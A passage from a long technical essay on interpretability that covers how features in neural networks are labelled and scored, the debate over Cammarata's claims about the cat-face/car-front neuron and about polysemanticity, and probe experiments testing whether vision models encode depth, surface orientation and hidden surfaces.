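large, with an adjustable weight on the second term. This is close to Usher's measure of mutual information, with a description in place of a cause. The subtraction prevents vague labels from winning. If "object" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.08 for regions in general, its score is 0.22 (using natural logarithms). If "mug" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, its score is 3.91, although it is the less probable of the two descriptions.

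Other methods use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, so nobody has to outline anything in the photographs. A researcher supplies a list of candidate words, and CLIP rates how well each word fits each photograph. The method then chooses the word whose ratings rise and fall most closely with the feature's activity.

Both approaches take their vocabulary from people describing photographs. Someone who sees the front of a mug writes "mug", partly because it is shorter than "mug-like facing surface" and partly because they believe a mug is there. The labels therefore reflect how people talk about pictures as well as what the feature does. Adding "front of a mug" to CLIP's list wouldn't help much, since the phrase would probably fit nearly the same photographs as "mug". Any small difference might come from the sort of caption in which people mention fronts.

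### Labels from language models, and two ways to score them

In 2023, OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to label neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given excerpts of text with a neuron's activity marked on each token (a word or piece of a word), and it wrote a description of the neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, was then given the description without the activity and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

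Suppose a neuron has activities of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2 on the words "a chipped mug and saucer". Given the label "mugs", the simulator guesses 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the label misses the response to "saucer". Correlation depends mostly on the large values, so a label can score well while leaving out all of the neuron's weak responses.

Detection is a scoring method that takes less compute. A judge, usually another language model, reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature should be active anywhere in the passage. The score depends heavily on which non-activating passages are included. Suppose the judge gets a hundred passages that activate the mug feature and a hundred random ones. The label "kitchenware" fits all of the first hundred and perhaps two of the random ones, so the judge is right 99% of the time. If the second hundred are all about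 plates and bowls instead, the judge is right only 50% of the time with the same label.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used both methods on neurons of a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using their descriptions, a judge could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Their simulation test is stricter than a correlation. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then put simulated activity in its place. In the neuron's high range, this repaired 73% of the damage that it could have repaired. They also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

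Labels in everyday use can be much worse. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, lists a sparse autoencoder unit from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B as "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle", a label written by a small, fast language model. The label doesn't show whether the unit responds to four unrelated things or the labeller failed to find what they have in common.

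### Agents and structured labels

A labeller that can run experiments could try to test its labels. MAIA, a system from 2024, is a language model with tools for making pictures, editing them and measuring a unit's activity. If its first label for a unit is "mugs", it can make a picture of a mug without a handle and revise the label if the activity falls. Tigges and colleagues had agents write their descriptions in a similar way.

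An agent can easily test whether a feature also responds to fake mugs, because it can request five hundred generated pictures of cardboard cut-outs instead of looking for one among 10,000 photographs. But no real mug or cut-out was photographed to make the generated pictures. If the feature responds to pictures of one and not the other, the cause must be a visible difference, such as the edge of the cardboard.

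Semantic regexes, introduced in 2025, improve the wording of labels by replacing free text with a small formal language. A label can specify an exact string, any form of a word, or anything within a topic, and can restrict these to a context. Two labellers are then less likely to describe the same feature differently, and a program can compare labels directly.

Nobody seems to have designed a language like this for the surfaces and bodies of objects, though it wouldn't be hard. One slot could hold the kind of thing, and another "image pattern", "facing surface", "whole outside" or "body". A labeller would have to fill in the second slot or leave it visibly blank, whereas with the label "mug" a reader can't see that nobody has chosen. But the new notation would also need a score that can check the labels written in it.

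### Why some labels must tie

Every score described so far depends on two lists. One contains the feature's activity on the test inputs. The other records whether, or how well, the label fits each input:

$$S = g\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n);\; c(x_1),\dots,c(x_n)\big)$$

Precision, overlap, correlation and detection accuracy are different choices of $g$. If two labels fit exactly the same test inputs, they have the same second list, so they get the same score whatever $g$ is. More varied inputs, such as cut-outs, can separate the scores of some pairs of labels, though not of Quine's.

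A language model used as a judge might score the label "undetached mug parts" lower than "mugs" because the phrase is unusual. The difference would come from how the judge processes English, since the feature's activity would be the same in both cases.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, proposed two sanity checks for the scores used to evaluate labels. One removes many of the correct tags from the test data, and the other adds many wrong ones. A sensible score should drop in both cases, but they found that many common scores barely change in at least one.

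In the earlier collection of 10,000 photographs, for example, the feature is active on 450 of the 500 mugs and on 4 cut-outs. The middle column below shows the effect of deleting half of the "mug" tags at random, and the right-hand column shows the effect of adding 500 wrong tags to photographs on which the feature is inactive.

| Score for the label "mug" | Correct tags | Half the tags missing | 500 wrong tags added |
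|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.991 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| F1 (combines the two) | 0.943 | 0.639 | 0.619 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.893 | 0.470 | 0.448 |

Precision does not count wrong tags, so a labelling method that reports only precision would give a perfect score to a label twice as broad as it should be. Recall does not count missing tags, so it would not penalize a label that was too narrow. F1 and overlap account for both kinds of error.

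Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each label from the GPT-2 XL project as a claim that the neuron is active for all text about a certain concept and for no other text. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. The labels also did badly as causal claims. Other researchers check such claims by steering, which means turning a feature up and watching the output.

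A more basic check is to score features that can't mean anything. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and found that the usual aggregate scores are often not enough to tell learned features from artefacts. One possible reason is that the inputs already have plenty of structure, and a random network preserves much of it. On the historical theories of function, a unit in an untrained network refers to nothing, but it can still have a sensible label and a respectable score.

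### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as one thing. The most famous dispute about this concerns neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) helped make it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things.

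The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several. With three neurons, the cat direction might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the car direction (0.6, −0.45, 0.66). These directions are perpendicular, so later layers can tell cats from cars. But the first neuron's activity is 0.6 for both, and anyone who looked only at that neuron would think the network did not distinguish them.

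On this account, the label "cat face or car front" lists the directions that happen to overlap with neuron 55, which has no referent of its own. The account also gave researchers a reason to train sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers, found curve detectors that no single neuron had shown, and split some polysemantic neurons into features that each respond to fewer things.

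In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, stopped supporting superposition as the explanation of such neurons. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes at length from an essay in which Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of cats and cars and spending a few seconds asking what one thing it might be. He decided it was a V shape.

The Chinese-language account *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that fox faces, bursts of flame and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, reduce its activity. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times) adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

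The old pictures misled people because InceptionV1 was trained on a great many images of cats and dogs. Optimisation therefore tended to add whiskers and fur to whatever it was drawing, and researchers mistook the fur for what the neuron detected. Cammarata's group changed the penalty so that the optimised picture stayed closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most, whereas earlier work had looked mainly at what excites it.

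The most persuasive evidence for the label "pointed things" is that round things suppress the neuron. The label "cat face or car front" gives no reason to expect this, whereas a neuron that detects V shapes might well be suppressed by curves. The flames and fireboats also help, because nobody would have added them to the old list in advance. But Cammarata found the label by looking at examples and then collected more that fit, and people can also find patterns that aren't there this way. A dobermann has a narrow, wedge-shaped head, so someone who knew only the label "pointed things" might easily have predicted that it would activate the neuron.

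It would be better to settle on the label first and then score it against pictures that nobody had looked at, including paper darts, slices of pizza and cats in profile. None of these accounts reports such a score for this neuron. The curve detectors in the same network have been tested much more thoroughly.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also revisits the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata says that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, as it should if the feature were stored there. He concludes that they were never dog neurons. In his account, they detect something that faces the camera squarely and has matching left and right sides, and the network uses this for both cars and dogs. He counts more than a hundred such neurons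 in InceptionV1.

He then retrained the network with modern improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. He could interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original, but says he can interpret 99–100% of them in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions covered coarser categories, such as many kinds of car where a larger version had several neurons, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. This is better evidence than the cat and car neuron because it compares whole networks, though it relies on the same judgement of what counts as interpretable.

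### "One main job"

Cammarata's claim about language models attracted the most attention. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he treats each as a separate pole. In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. His 2023 project explained 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure.

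As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the standard all changed. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but most of the uncertainty comes from the standard used to judge the neurons.

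Cammarata says the share of neurons that appear polysemantic depends on how far down the range of activity one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines of the period. He explains such cases, and most apparent polysemanticity, by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from what it first detected to related things, and from those to others. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

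IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, according to the article. Hindustan Times reports that he has also said it is much easier to explain some of what a neuron does than to guarantee that the explanation is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed things might do something quite different, and dangerous, in combination with another neuron.

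Other researchers were harsher. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped test the GPT-2 XL labels in 2023, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

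Nanda's complaint about looseness seems right for some of the examples and wrong for others. Cammarata found one neuron that was active for "pr", for apparent gibberish in web addresses, and for some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained words with "pr". Anyone can repeat that check, and it supports the label. "Diy" and "do it yourself" are obviously connected in meaning, but the string "iy" doesn't share that meaning, and the three belong together only because one grew out of another. A label such as "iy, diy and things people do themselves" is still a list of alternatives. Knowing how the list grew may explain why the network has it, and perhaps what the neuron will respond to next, but it doesn't make the list a single property.

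The companion paper is more cautious than the essay. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activity into modes according to the circuits that produce and use it. They find that most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the rest, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. They test what the neuron does in the network, so their results depend less on whether a person can think of a good word for a set of examples.

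### A V in the picture or a V in the world

Replacing "cat face or car front" with "V shape" resembles a step up the column in Roche and Sober's diagram. The new label fits everything the old one did, and flames as well, so neither higher precision nor the absence of the word "or" counts in its favour. The label is justified only if it predicts which V-shaped things activate the neuron and which round things suppress it.

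The row of the diagram raises a separate difficulty, because "V shape" can describe an arrangement of pixels or the form of a photographed object. A fox's face narrows towards the muzzle, and its outline in a photograph taken from the front is also a V. The two usually occur together, but in a few cases only one would be present.

| What the camera sees | Form in the world | Shape in the picture |
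|---|---|---|
| The ceiling of a long corridor | Two parallel edges | A V, because of perspective |
| An ice-cream cone, point towards the camera | Tapers to a point | A circle |
| A fox's face on a poster | Flat paper | A V |

If the neuron is active for the corridor and the poster but not for the cone, the label should say that it responds to V-shaped contours in the picture. The existing examples tend to support this label. A pool table is rectangular, and its sides converge only when it is photographed at an angle, so if the converging sides activate the neuron, the V is in the picture. Flames and jets of water do taper in the world, but they have no solid body and hardly any surface, so they can't have the front of a solid object in common with a fox and a car.

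Related work on other neurons doesn't settle the matter. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested single units of an image classifier the way neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex. Many units were selective for the curvature of a boundary wherever it appeared in the picture. This is a modest kind of constancy, because moving an outline across a picture doesn't change its flat shape. The units could therefore respond steadily without tracking any shape in three dimensions.

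The neurons for objects that squarely face the viewer are harder to classify. They could be labelled "faces the camera", which describes an object's orientation to the viewer and applies only to things with a front and a back, or "has matching left and right halves", which describes the picture. A plain vase would test which label is better, since it looks symmetrical from every side but has no front. If the neurons are active for the vase from every side, "matching halves" is the better label, and the essay overstates what they represent when it describes them in terms of pose.

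Cammarata advises labellers who get stuck to ask how they would describe the neuron if they couldn't use groups of nouns. This worked well for neuron 55. But most of these nouns name kinds of objects, and without them a labeller has little left to describe except shapes, colours and poses. A labeller who followed the advice for the mug feature would write something like "upright cylinder with a loop on one side", which fits a good cut-out as well as it fits a mug. The rule for writing labels would then determine whether the label described an object or its appearance, before anyone had looked at how the feature behaves.

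## Experiments that read depth, surface orientation and shape out of features

A verbal label such as "mug" usually doesn't specify whether a feature refers to the whole object or only to its visible surface. Researchers can instead try to estimate from a network's activations for a photograph how far away each part of the scene is, which way it faces, or what lies behind it. The front of a mug, its whole outside and its clay differ in geometry, so these experiments can distinguish some of the possible referents without relying on verbal labels.

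### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read one quantity out of a network's activations. Many image models divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and compute a list of activations for each. The simplest probe for depth multiplies a patch's activations $a$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant:

$$\hat d = w \cdot a + b$$

Here $\hat d$ is the estimated distance from the camera to whatever the patch shows. The researchers need photographs for which they know the true distance $d$, perhaps from a depth camera. They choose $w$ and $b$ to minimize the sum of $(\hat d - d)^2$ over some of the photographs, and test the probe on others. The image model's weights stay frozen.

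A probe for orientation outputs the surface normal, an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface. In the middle of a mug's near side, the normals point at the camera, and towards the edges they turn to the left and right. Depth and normals together are roughly the contents of Marr's 2½-D sketch.

Depth and surface normals both describe the facing surface. They differ between a mug and a flat cut-out, which has no curve. But a half-mug glued to a wall has the same visible depths and normals as a whole mug, and so does a double-walled plastic copy. Even a perfect score at predicting depth and normals would therefore not show that a network represents the back of the mug or the clay it is made of.

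### Depth and normals in 26 models

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tested 26 publicly available versions of image models trained in ten different ways. They kept the models frozen because success after further training could mean that a model already represented depth, or only that its weights were a good starting point for learning it.

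They used a more complicated probe than the formula above, a small convolutional network that combined activations from several layers, because they saw no reason to expect a model to store depth in one layer or in a form that a weighted sum can recover. For photographs of rooms, the probe estimated distances of up to 10 metres. For photographs of single objects, it estimated depth on a scale from 0 at the nearest point to 1 at the farthest, because probes trained on real distances had learned little more than each object's average distance.

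The table gives the percentage of pixels that the probe got right. A depth estimate counts as right if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and a surface normal if it is within 11.25° of the true direction.

| Model | What it learned to do | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match crops and fill in hidden patches | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
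| DeiT III | Classify images | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generate images from text | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| MiDaS | Estimate depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| SAM | Outline things | 75.6 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 36.7 |
| CLIP, transformer | Match images with captions | 52.5 | 24.3 | 30.1 | 16.2 |
| CLIP, convolutional | Match images with captions | 78.1 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 31.3 |

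DINOv2 outperformed MiDaS, although it had trained without any depth information and MiDaS had trained almost entirely on it. DINOv2's developers did use the room photographs, among other collections, to choose its training data, which may have helped.

The room scores also allow large errors. For something 2 metres away, any estimate between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts as right. The visible half of a mug is only about 4 centimetres deep, so a network could score 100% on depth in rooms even if it represented every mug as flat. The object scores are better evidence about curved surfaces, because a flat estimate would do badly on them. However, the probe was trained and tested on the same 34 objects, photographed in different poses and surroundings. If a network's activations identified the object and its pose, the probe could have learned the 34 shapes itself instead of reading them from the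 activations.

El Banani and colleagues conclude that most of the models encode the depth and orientation of the visible surface, with vision-language models such as CLIP the notable exception. Probes on CLIP's activations seemed to rely on rules of thumb such as "floor pixels are close". But the two versions of CLIP tested learned from captions in the same dataset, and changing the architecture from a transformer to a convolutional network raised the room score from 52.5% to 78.1%. Learning from captions therefore can't be the whole explanation for CLIP's weakness, and the study doesn't establish the cause. Switching to a convolutional network had mixed effects in other kinds of model. Among models that learn by filling in hidden patches, the convolutional one scored 82.7% on rooms and the transformer 67.9%, although the convolutional one had also trained on more images. Among image classifiers,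 the convolutional one did worse than the transformer DeiT III.

Models that did well on depth generally did well on normals too, with correlations above 0.82. Within DINOv2, though, the errors in depth and normals were only weakly correlated on the room photographs, at 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. This is a little surprising if the network contains a single description of the visible surface, because changes in depth across a surface determine its normals. Some mismatch is inevitable, since an estimate that puts a whole wall half a metre too far away still gets the wall's orientation right. But El Banani and colleagues suggest that depth and orientation depend on different visual cues, in which case the probes may be putting together two partial descriptions.

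### Matching points between views

The same study also measured multi-view consistency, which needs no probe. It takes two photographs of one object and works like this:

1. For each location $p$ on the object in the first photograph, the program finds the two locations in the second photograph with the most similar activations, $q_0$ and $q_1$.
2. It scores how clearly the best match beats the runner-up, where $D$ is the distance between two lists of activations:

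$$r = 1 - \frac{D(p,q_0)}{D(p,q_1)}$$

3. It keeps the 1,000 matches with the highest scores and counts how many join points that are close together on the real object.

If the tip of a mug's handle is at distance 0.1 from its best match and 0.4 from its second-best, $r$ is 0.75. A patch of plain glaze might have distances of 0.38 and 0.40, so $r$ would be 0.05 and the program would probably discard the patch.

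Here are the percentages of correct matches for objects, grouped by the angle between the two views. Each model's figures come from the layer with the highest average.

| Model | Up to 30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| SAM | 88.2 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 84.7 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 19.6 |
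| CLIP, transformer | 41.8 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 10.5 |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a point visible in only one photograph has no correct match. Each camera sees about half of a round mug's side, so two cameras 120° apart share only a third of what each sees. But the reduced overlap can't explain why Stable Diffusion starts level with DINOv2 and ends with about a third of DINOv2's score.

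When El Banani and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's activations to match parts of different chairs, the model rarely matched a leg with a seat, but it would match a leg with the wrong leg when the viewpoints were very different. They think the activations combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, something like "the chair leg on the right", which is a different leg when the chair is seen from behind.

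This test distinguishes activations that track a patch of the object's surface from those that track a patch of the picture. If activations follow a point on the glaze as the camera moves, they more plausibly refer to the glaze than to any arrangement of pixels. The test can't show that they refer to anything beyond the surface, because only points visible in both photographs have a correct match. A network could pass it perfectly by giving each patch of glaze its own activation pattern, without representing that the patches belong to one mug.

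El Banani and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent across similar views but not in three dimensions. They suggest that the models might store separate descriptions for separate views, as some theories of human shape perception propose, or might just be good models of images. Neither explanation would show that the mug feature fails to refer to mugs, since a viewer-centred description can still describe a mug.

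### Video models and shared coordinates

Later researchers often treated good matching as a sign that a network encodes three-dimensional shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, found cases in which the two did not go together. They took four frames from a video and trained a probe to estimate the depth of every visible pixel, the camera's position, and a point map. The camera in these videos usually circles an object or moves through a scene. A point map gives the location of each visible pixel in coordinates fixed by the first frame. For a mug, a correct point map places the handle at the same point in space whether it appears on the left or the right of the picture.

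| Frozen model | Kind of model | Depth error, objects | Point error, objects | Depth error, scenes | Point error, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Single images | 0.209 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | Video, self-supervised | 0.214 | 0.439 | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| CogVideoX | Video generator | 0.231 | 0.485 | 0.608 | 1.748 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Video generator | 0.151 | 0.284 | 0.323 | 1.051 |
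| Fast3R | Trained to reconstruct 3D | 0.145 | 0.262 | 0.514 | 1.379 |

DINOv2 is slightly better than V-JEPA at depth but much worse at placing points in shared coordinates. But when Huang and colleagues matched points between frames of the object videos, DINOv2 did particularly well, and V-JEPA also did better than video generators whose point errors were similar or lower. WAN2.1-14B, which was trained only to generate video, came close to Fast3R on objects and beat it on a kind of scene that Fast3R hadn't been trained on.

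Matching can make a network's features look more or less informative than they are. A feature that means only "handle" would match handles correctly from any angle, but wouldn't show where any of them was. A network can also fail to match because its activations contain information that matching doesn't need. Suppose the first of two activations identifies the part of a mug and the second records that part's movement across the picture. The handle has activations (3, 0) in one frame. In the next frame it is moving and has (3, 4), while the rim has (1, 0). The nearest match for the handle is then the rim, at distance 2, because the handle itself is at distance 4. A probe would give no weight to the second activation. Huang and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in video models. They also suspect that matching gets worse because researchers add noise to a video generator's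 input before reading its activations. Among the video generators alone, the two measures did agree.

DINOv2 processed each frame alone, so the probe had to infer how the views fitted together. This put DINOv2 at a disadvantage on point maps, and the study included it as a control for that reason. The "true" positions came from another network, VGGT, which reconstructs scenes from photographs, although VGGT had every frame and the probe had only four.

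A video that circles a mug shows most of its outside, so an accurate set of point maps covers more of the bounding surface than a single depth map does. The set still contains only facing surfaces, since every point in it is visible in some frame.

Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, tried to give DINOv2 the consistency across views that it lacks. They added layers that let every patch in one photograph exchange information with every patch in the others, and trained the model so that activations for the same point would match across views. A penalty kept the activations close to DINOv2's own. In rooms that weren't in the training data, the average matching error fell from 0.103 to 0.025 of the image size. Lightly retraining DINOv2 on the matching task while it still processed each image separately achieved most of this improvement, reducing the error to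 0.035.

They then probed for surface normals, but in one set of coordinates for all the photographs. This is harder than it sounds. When a camera moves a quarter of the way round a mug, the patch of glaze nearest to it faces the camera both before and after, so the two patches have the same normal relative to the camera. In shared coordinates, their normals are 90° apart. Converting one to the other requires the camera's rotation $R$:

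$$n_{\text{shared}} = R\, n_{\text{camera}}$$

A typical error was 56° with the original DINOv2 and 32° with the new model. It was 54° with *Splat and Distill* (2026), which teaches DINOv2 about geometry but still processes images one at a time. Part of the gap between DINOv2 and the new model may arise because the full version of the new model receives the camera positions, and therefore $R$, as input, whereas with DINOv2 the probe has to infer $R$. A version of the new model without camera positions matched points almost as well, and comparing its normals with DINOv2's would be fairer.

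The experiment shows that a network can learn features that stay consistent for a given patch of surface as the camera moves. It is weaker evidence about ordinary DINOv2, because the experiment's training made the features consistent. Newer image models don't clearly develop this consistency without such training. In Segre and colleagues' tests, the unmodified DINOv3 had a matching error of 0.1025 in rooms, compared with 0.1029 for a smaller version of DINOv2.

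### The features behind a depth estimate

All these probes read a whole layer, so they don't show what any single feature does. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked at individual features by training a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2. They scored each unit's importance for depth by multiplying its average activity by the effect of its direction on a linear depth probe:

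$$\text{importance}_i = \bar f_i \,(v_i \cdot w)$$

As before, $f_i$ is the unit's activity, $v_i$ is its direction and $w$ contains the probe's weights. A unit with an average activity of 0.5 and an overlap of 2 with the probe scores 1. A mug unit could be ten times as active and still score 0 if its direction is perpendicular to $w$.

Fel and colleagues tested what the most important units respond to by removing some visual cues from photographs and keeping others. For example, one kind of blurring suppressed shadows, while a filter kept mainly the sharp lines that show perspective. The units fell into three main groups: some responded to lines that converge with distance, some to shadows and gradual changes in light, and some to places where fine texture gives way to coarse.

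A unit that represented the distance of a surface should show a kind of perceptual constancy, staying active when the shadows disappear as long as perspective still shows the distance. A unit that loses its activity when one cue is removed looks more like a detector of that cue, which is an arrangement of light and dark in the picture. Depth might then first appear in the probe, when it adds up many such units. A few units had mixed sensitivities or combined several cues, and those are better candidates for referring to the facing surface.

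For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three units most important for classification was active in patches around the animal but not on it. This unit became inactive when Fel and colleagues removed the animal from the picture. The activations for one patch can therefore contain information about something visible only in other patches. A probe that estimates the depth of a mug from a patch on its handle, for example, may be using information about a shadow on the table.

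### Surfaces behind the visible one

A probe that tests for more than the facing surface has to predict something the camera can't see. *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (Akola and Fouhey, 2026) trained one to estimate a layered depth image. An ordinary depth map records the distance to the first surface along each line of sight, and a layered one also records the distances to the next few. A line through the middle of an empty mug crosses four surfaces: the outside and inside of the near wall, then the inside and outside of the far wall.

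They used two models that reconstruct scenes from photographs, VGGT and WorldMirror, and retrained only the last layer of each model's depth decoder to output four depths instead of one. The average error was 19.7% of the true distance with VGGT and 16.7% with WorldMirror. Predicting the same average layered depth image for every photograph gave an error of 31.9%.

Of the results from frozen models, this one comes closest to the bounding surface, but the models may have scored well without encoding anything about hidden surfaces. If the scores include the visible layer, a model that is good at ordinary depth would beat the average on that alone. Rooms are also regular. There is usually a wall some way behind a sofa, and a probe could learn this from the training examples, given only the sofa's position. Training the same probe on the visible depth map alone would help test these explanations.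 If it did much worse, the models' activations must contain more information about what is out of sight than the depth map does.

The number of photographs the model received would also matter, because a surface hidden in one may be visible in another, and the model could combine them. The main part of the same paper has a similar ambiguity. It trains a large image generator to produce depth maps for new viewpoints from the frozen activations, and the generator's training included enough scenes for it to supply much of the hidden geometry by itself.

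These experiments cannot distinguish the ceramic mug from its double-walled plastic copy. A line through the copy crosses eight surfaces instead of four, but the two mugs' photographs are identical, so the probe must produce the same output for both.

*Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026), a test on fossils, had a more negative result. It trained a decoder to draw the complete outline of a leaf when part of it was missing or covered. With the image model frozen, the decoder drew a smooth, roughly elliptical shape that ignored the form of the particular leaf. It did better when the image model was trained too. The paper's explanation is that the frozen features describe what is present very well, but a simple decoder can't turn that into knowledge of how leaves are shaped. A larger decoder might have managed it, but it would then have been harder to tell whether the knowledge was in the image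 model or the decoder.

Other tests that seem to concern hidden surfaces often measure only visible ones. *Depth Any Seen* (2026) estimates several depths for one pixel, but only for surfaces visible through something transparent, such as a mug behind a wine glass. *Spectral Probing of Feature Upsamplers in 2D-to-3D Scene Reconstruction* (2026) uses Feat2GS, a method that builds a 3D scene of soft coloured blobs from a model's features and draws it from a new viewpoint. Researchers can compare the drawing with a real photograph, so they don't need measured depths. But the comparison tests knowledge of unseen surfaces only where the new viewpoint shows something the original photographs missed.

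*SOCO* (2026) adds a linear probe for the direction from which a camera views an object. If a mug's handle points straight away from the camera, the right answer depends on a part that isn't visible. But the lack of a visible handle is strong evidence that the handle is at the back, so the probe could succeed without the model representing the handle.

### Whether the probe does the work

The standing objection to all these experiments is that a probe might compute the depth itself. The picture already contains everything that the network could use to work out depth, and the network can only lose some of it:

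$$I(\text{depth};\ \text{activations}) \le I(\text{depth};\ \text{pixels})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. A large enough probe trained on enough photographs could estimate depth straight from the pixels, as MiDaS does, so we learn little from the fact that some probe can read depth from a layer. We learn more if a simple probe can do it with little training, because then the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to estimate depth.

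A control task measures how much a probe can learn without help from the network. Researchers give the probe the same activations but replace the true answers with arbitrary ones assigned by a fixed rule. Every patch that shows part of a handle might count as 3 metres away, for example, and every patch that shows a rim as 7. If the probe gets 90% right on real depth and 85% on the arbitrary distances, it can learn almost any rule, and its success with real depth means little. If it gets only 20% on the arbitrary distances, the activations must make real depth especially easy to read. Training the probe on raw pixels, or on the activations of a network with random weights, gives a different kind of baseline.

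The comparison between models in El Banani and colleagues' study partly controls for the probe's own contribution. The same kind of probe got 93% of room depths right with DINOv2 and 52% with the transformer version of CLIP, so the probe can't account for all of DINOv2's accuracy. But a probe given the pixels directly might do better than 52%, because CLIP may have discarded details that the pixels still contain.

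Huang and colleagues included two models as reference points: DINOv2, which shares no information between frames, and Fast3R, which was trained to reconstruct scenes. When they halved the probe's width and retested four models, the ranking on the scene videos stayed the same, which supports their conclusions. But the point error rose by 25% for WAN2.1-14B and only 8% for V-JEPA, so the size of WAN's lead depends partly on how much the probe can compute.

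They also tested how much training was necessary. They trained the VGGT design from scratch on the same object and scene videos, then replaced its image features with frozen ones from WAN. The version with WAN's features usually did better with less than a tenth of the training data than the original did with all of it. That is hard to explain if the later layers computed the geometry without relying much on WAN's features.

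### Information that is present but not used

Even with good controls, a probe shows only that information is available. In Baker and colleagues' terms, an easily read depth signal carries information in a usable format, but the network may never use it. DINOv2 has no output for depth. It might encode depth because that helps it match two crops of a photograph, or depth might be easy to calculate from shadows and perspective lines that it encodes for other reasons. Fel and colleagues' importance scores don't settle this, because the weights $w$ belong to a probe added afterwards. The scores show which units a depth estimate would draw on, but they don't show which units DINOv2 itself relies on for depth.

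If a robot's gripper used the probe's output, that use might give the features a function on Shea's theory, but it still wouldn't show that DINOv2 itself uses depth.

To find out whether a network uses depth, researchers have to change the depth signal and see whether the network's output changes, as they have done with an image generator. The mug feature needs a similar test, because a layer can contain an accurate map of every visible surface even if the mug feature contributes nothing to that map and perhaps responds the same way to a curved mug and a flat cut-out.

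## Experiments with occlusion, texture, pictures and words

A researcher can test whether the mug feature distinguishes a mug from a cut-out by showing the network both. Psychologists and computer scientists have made pictures for this purpose that separate an object's outline, texture and body. They designed many of the tests for people or animals before anyone tried them on networks.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

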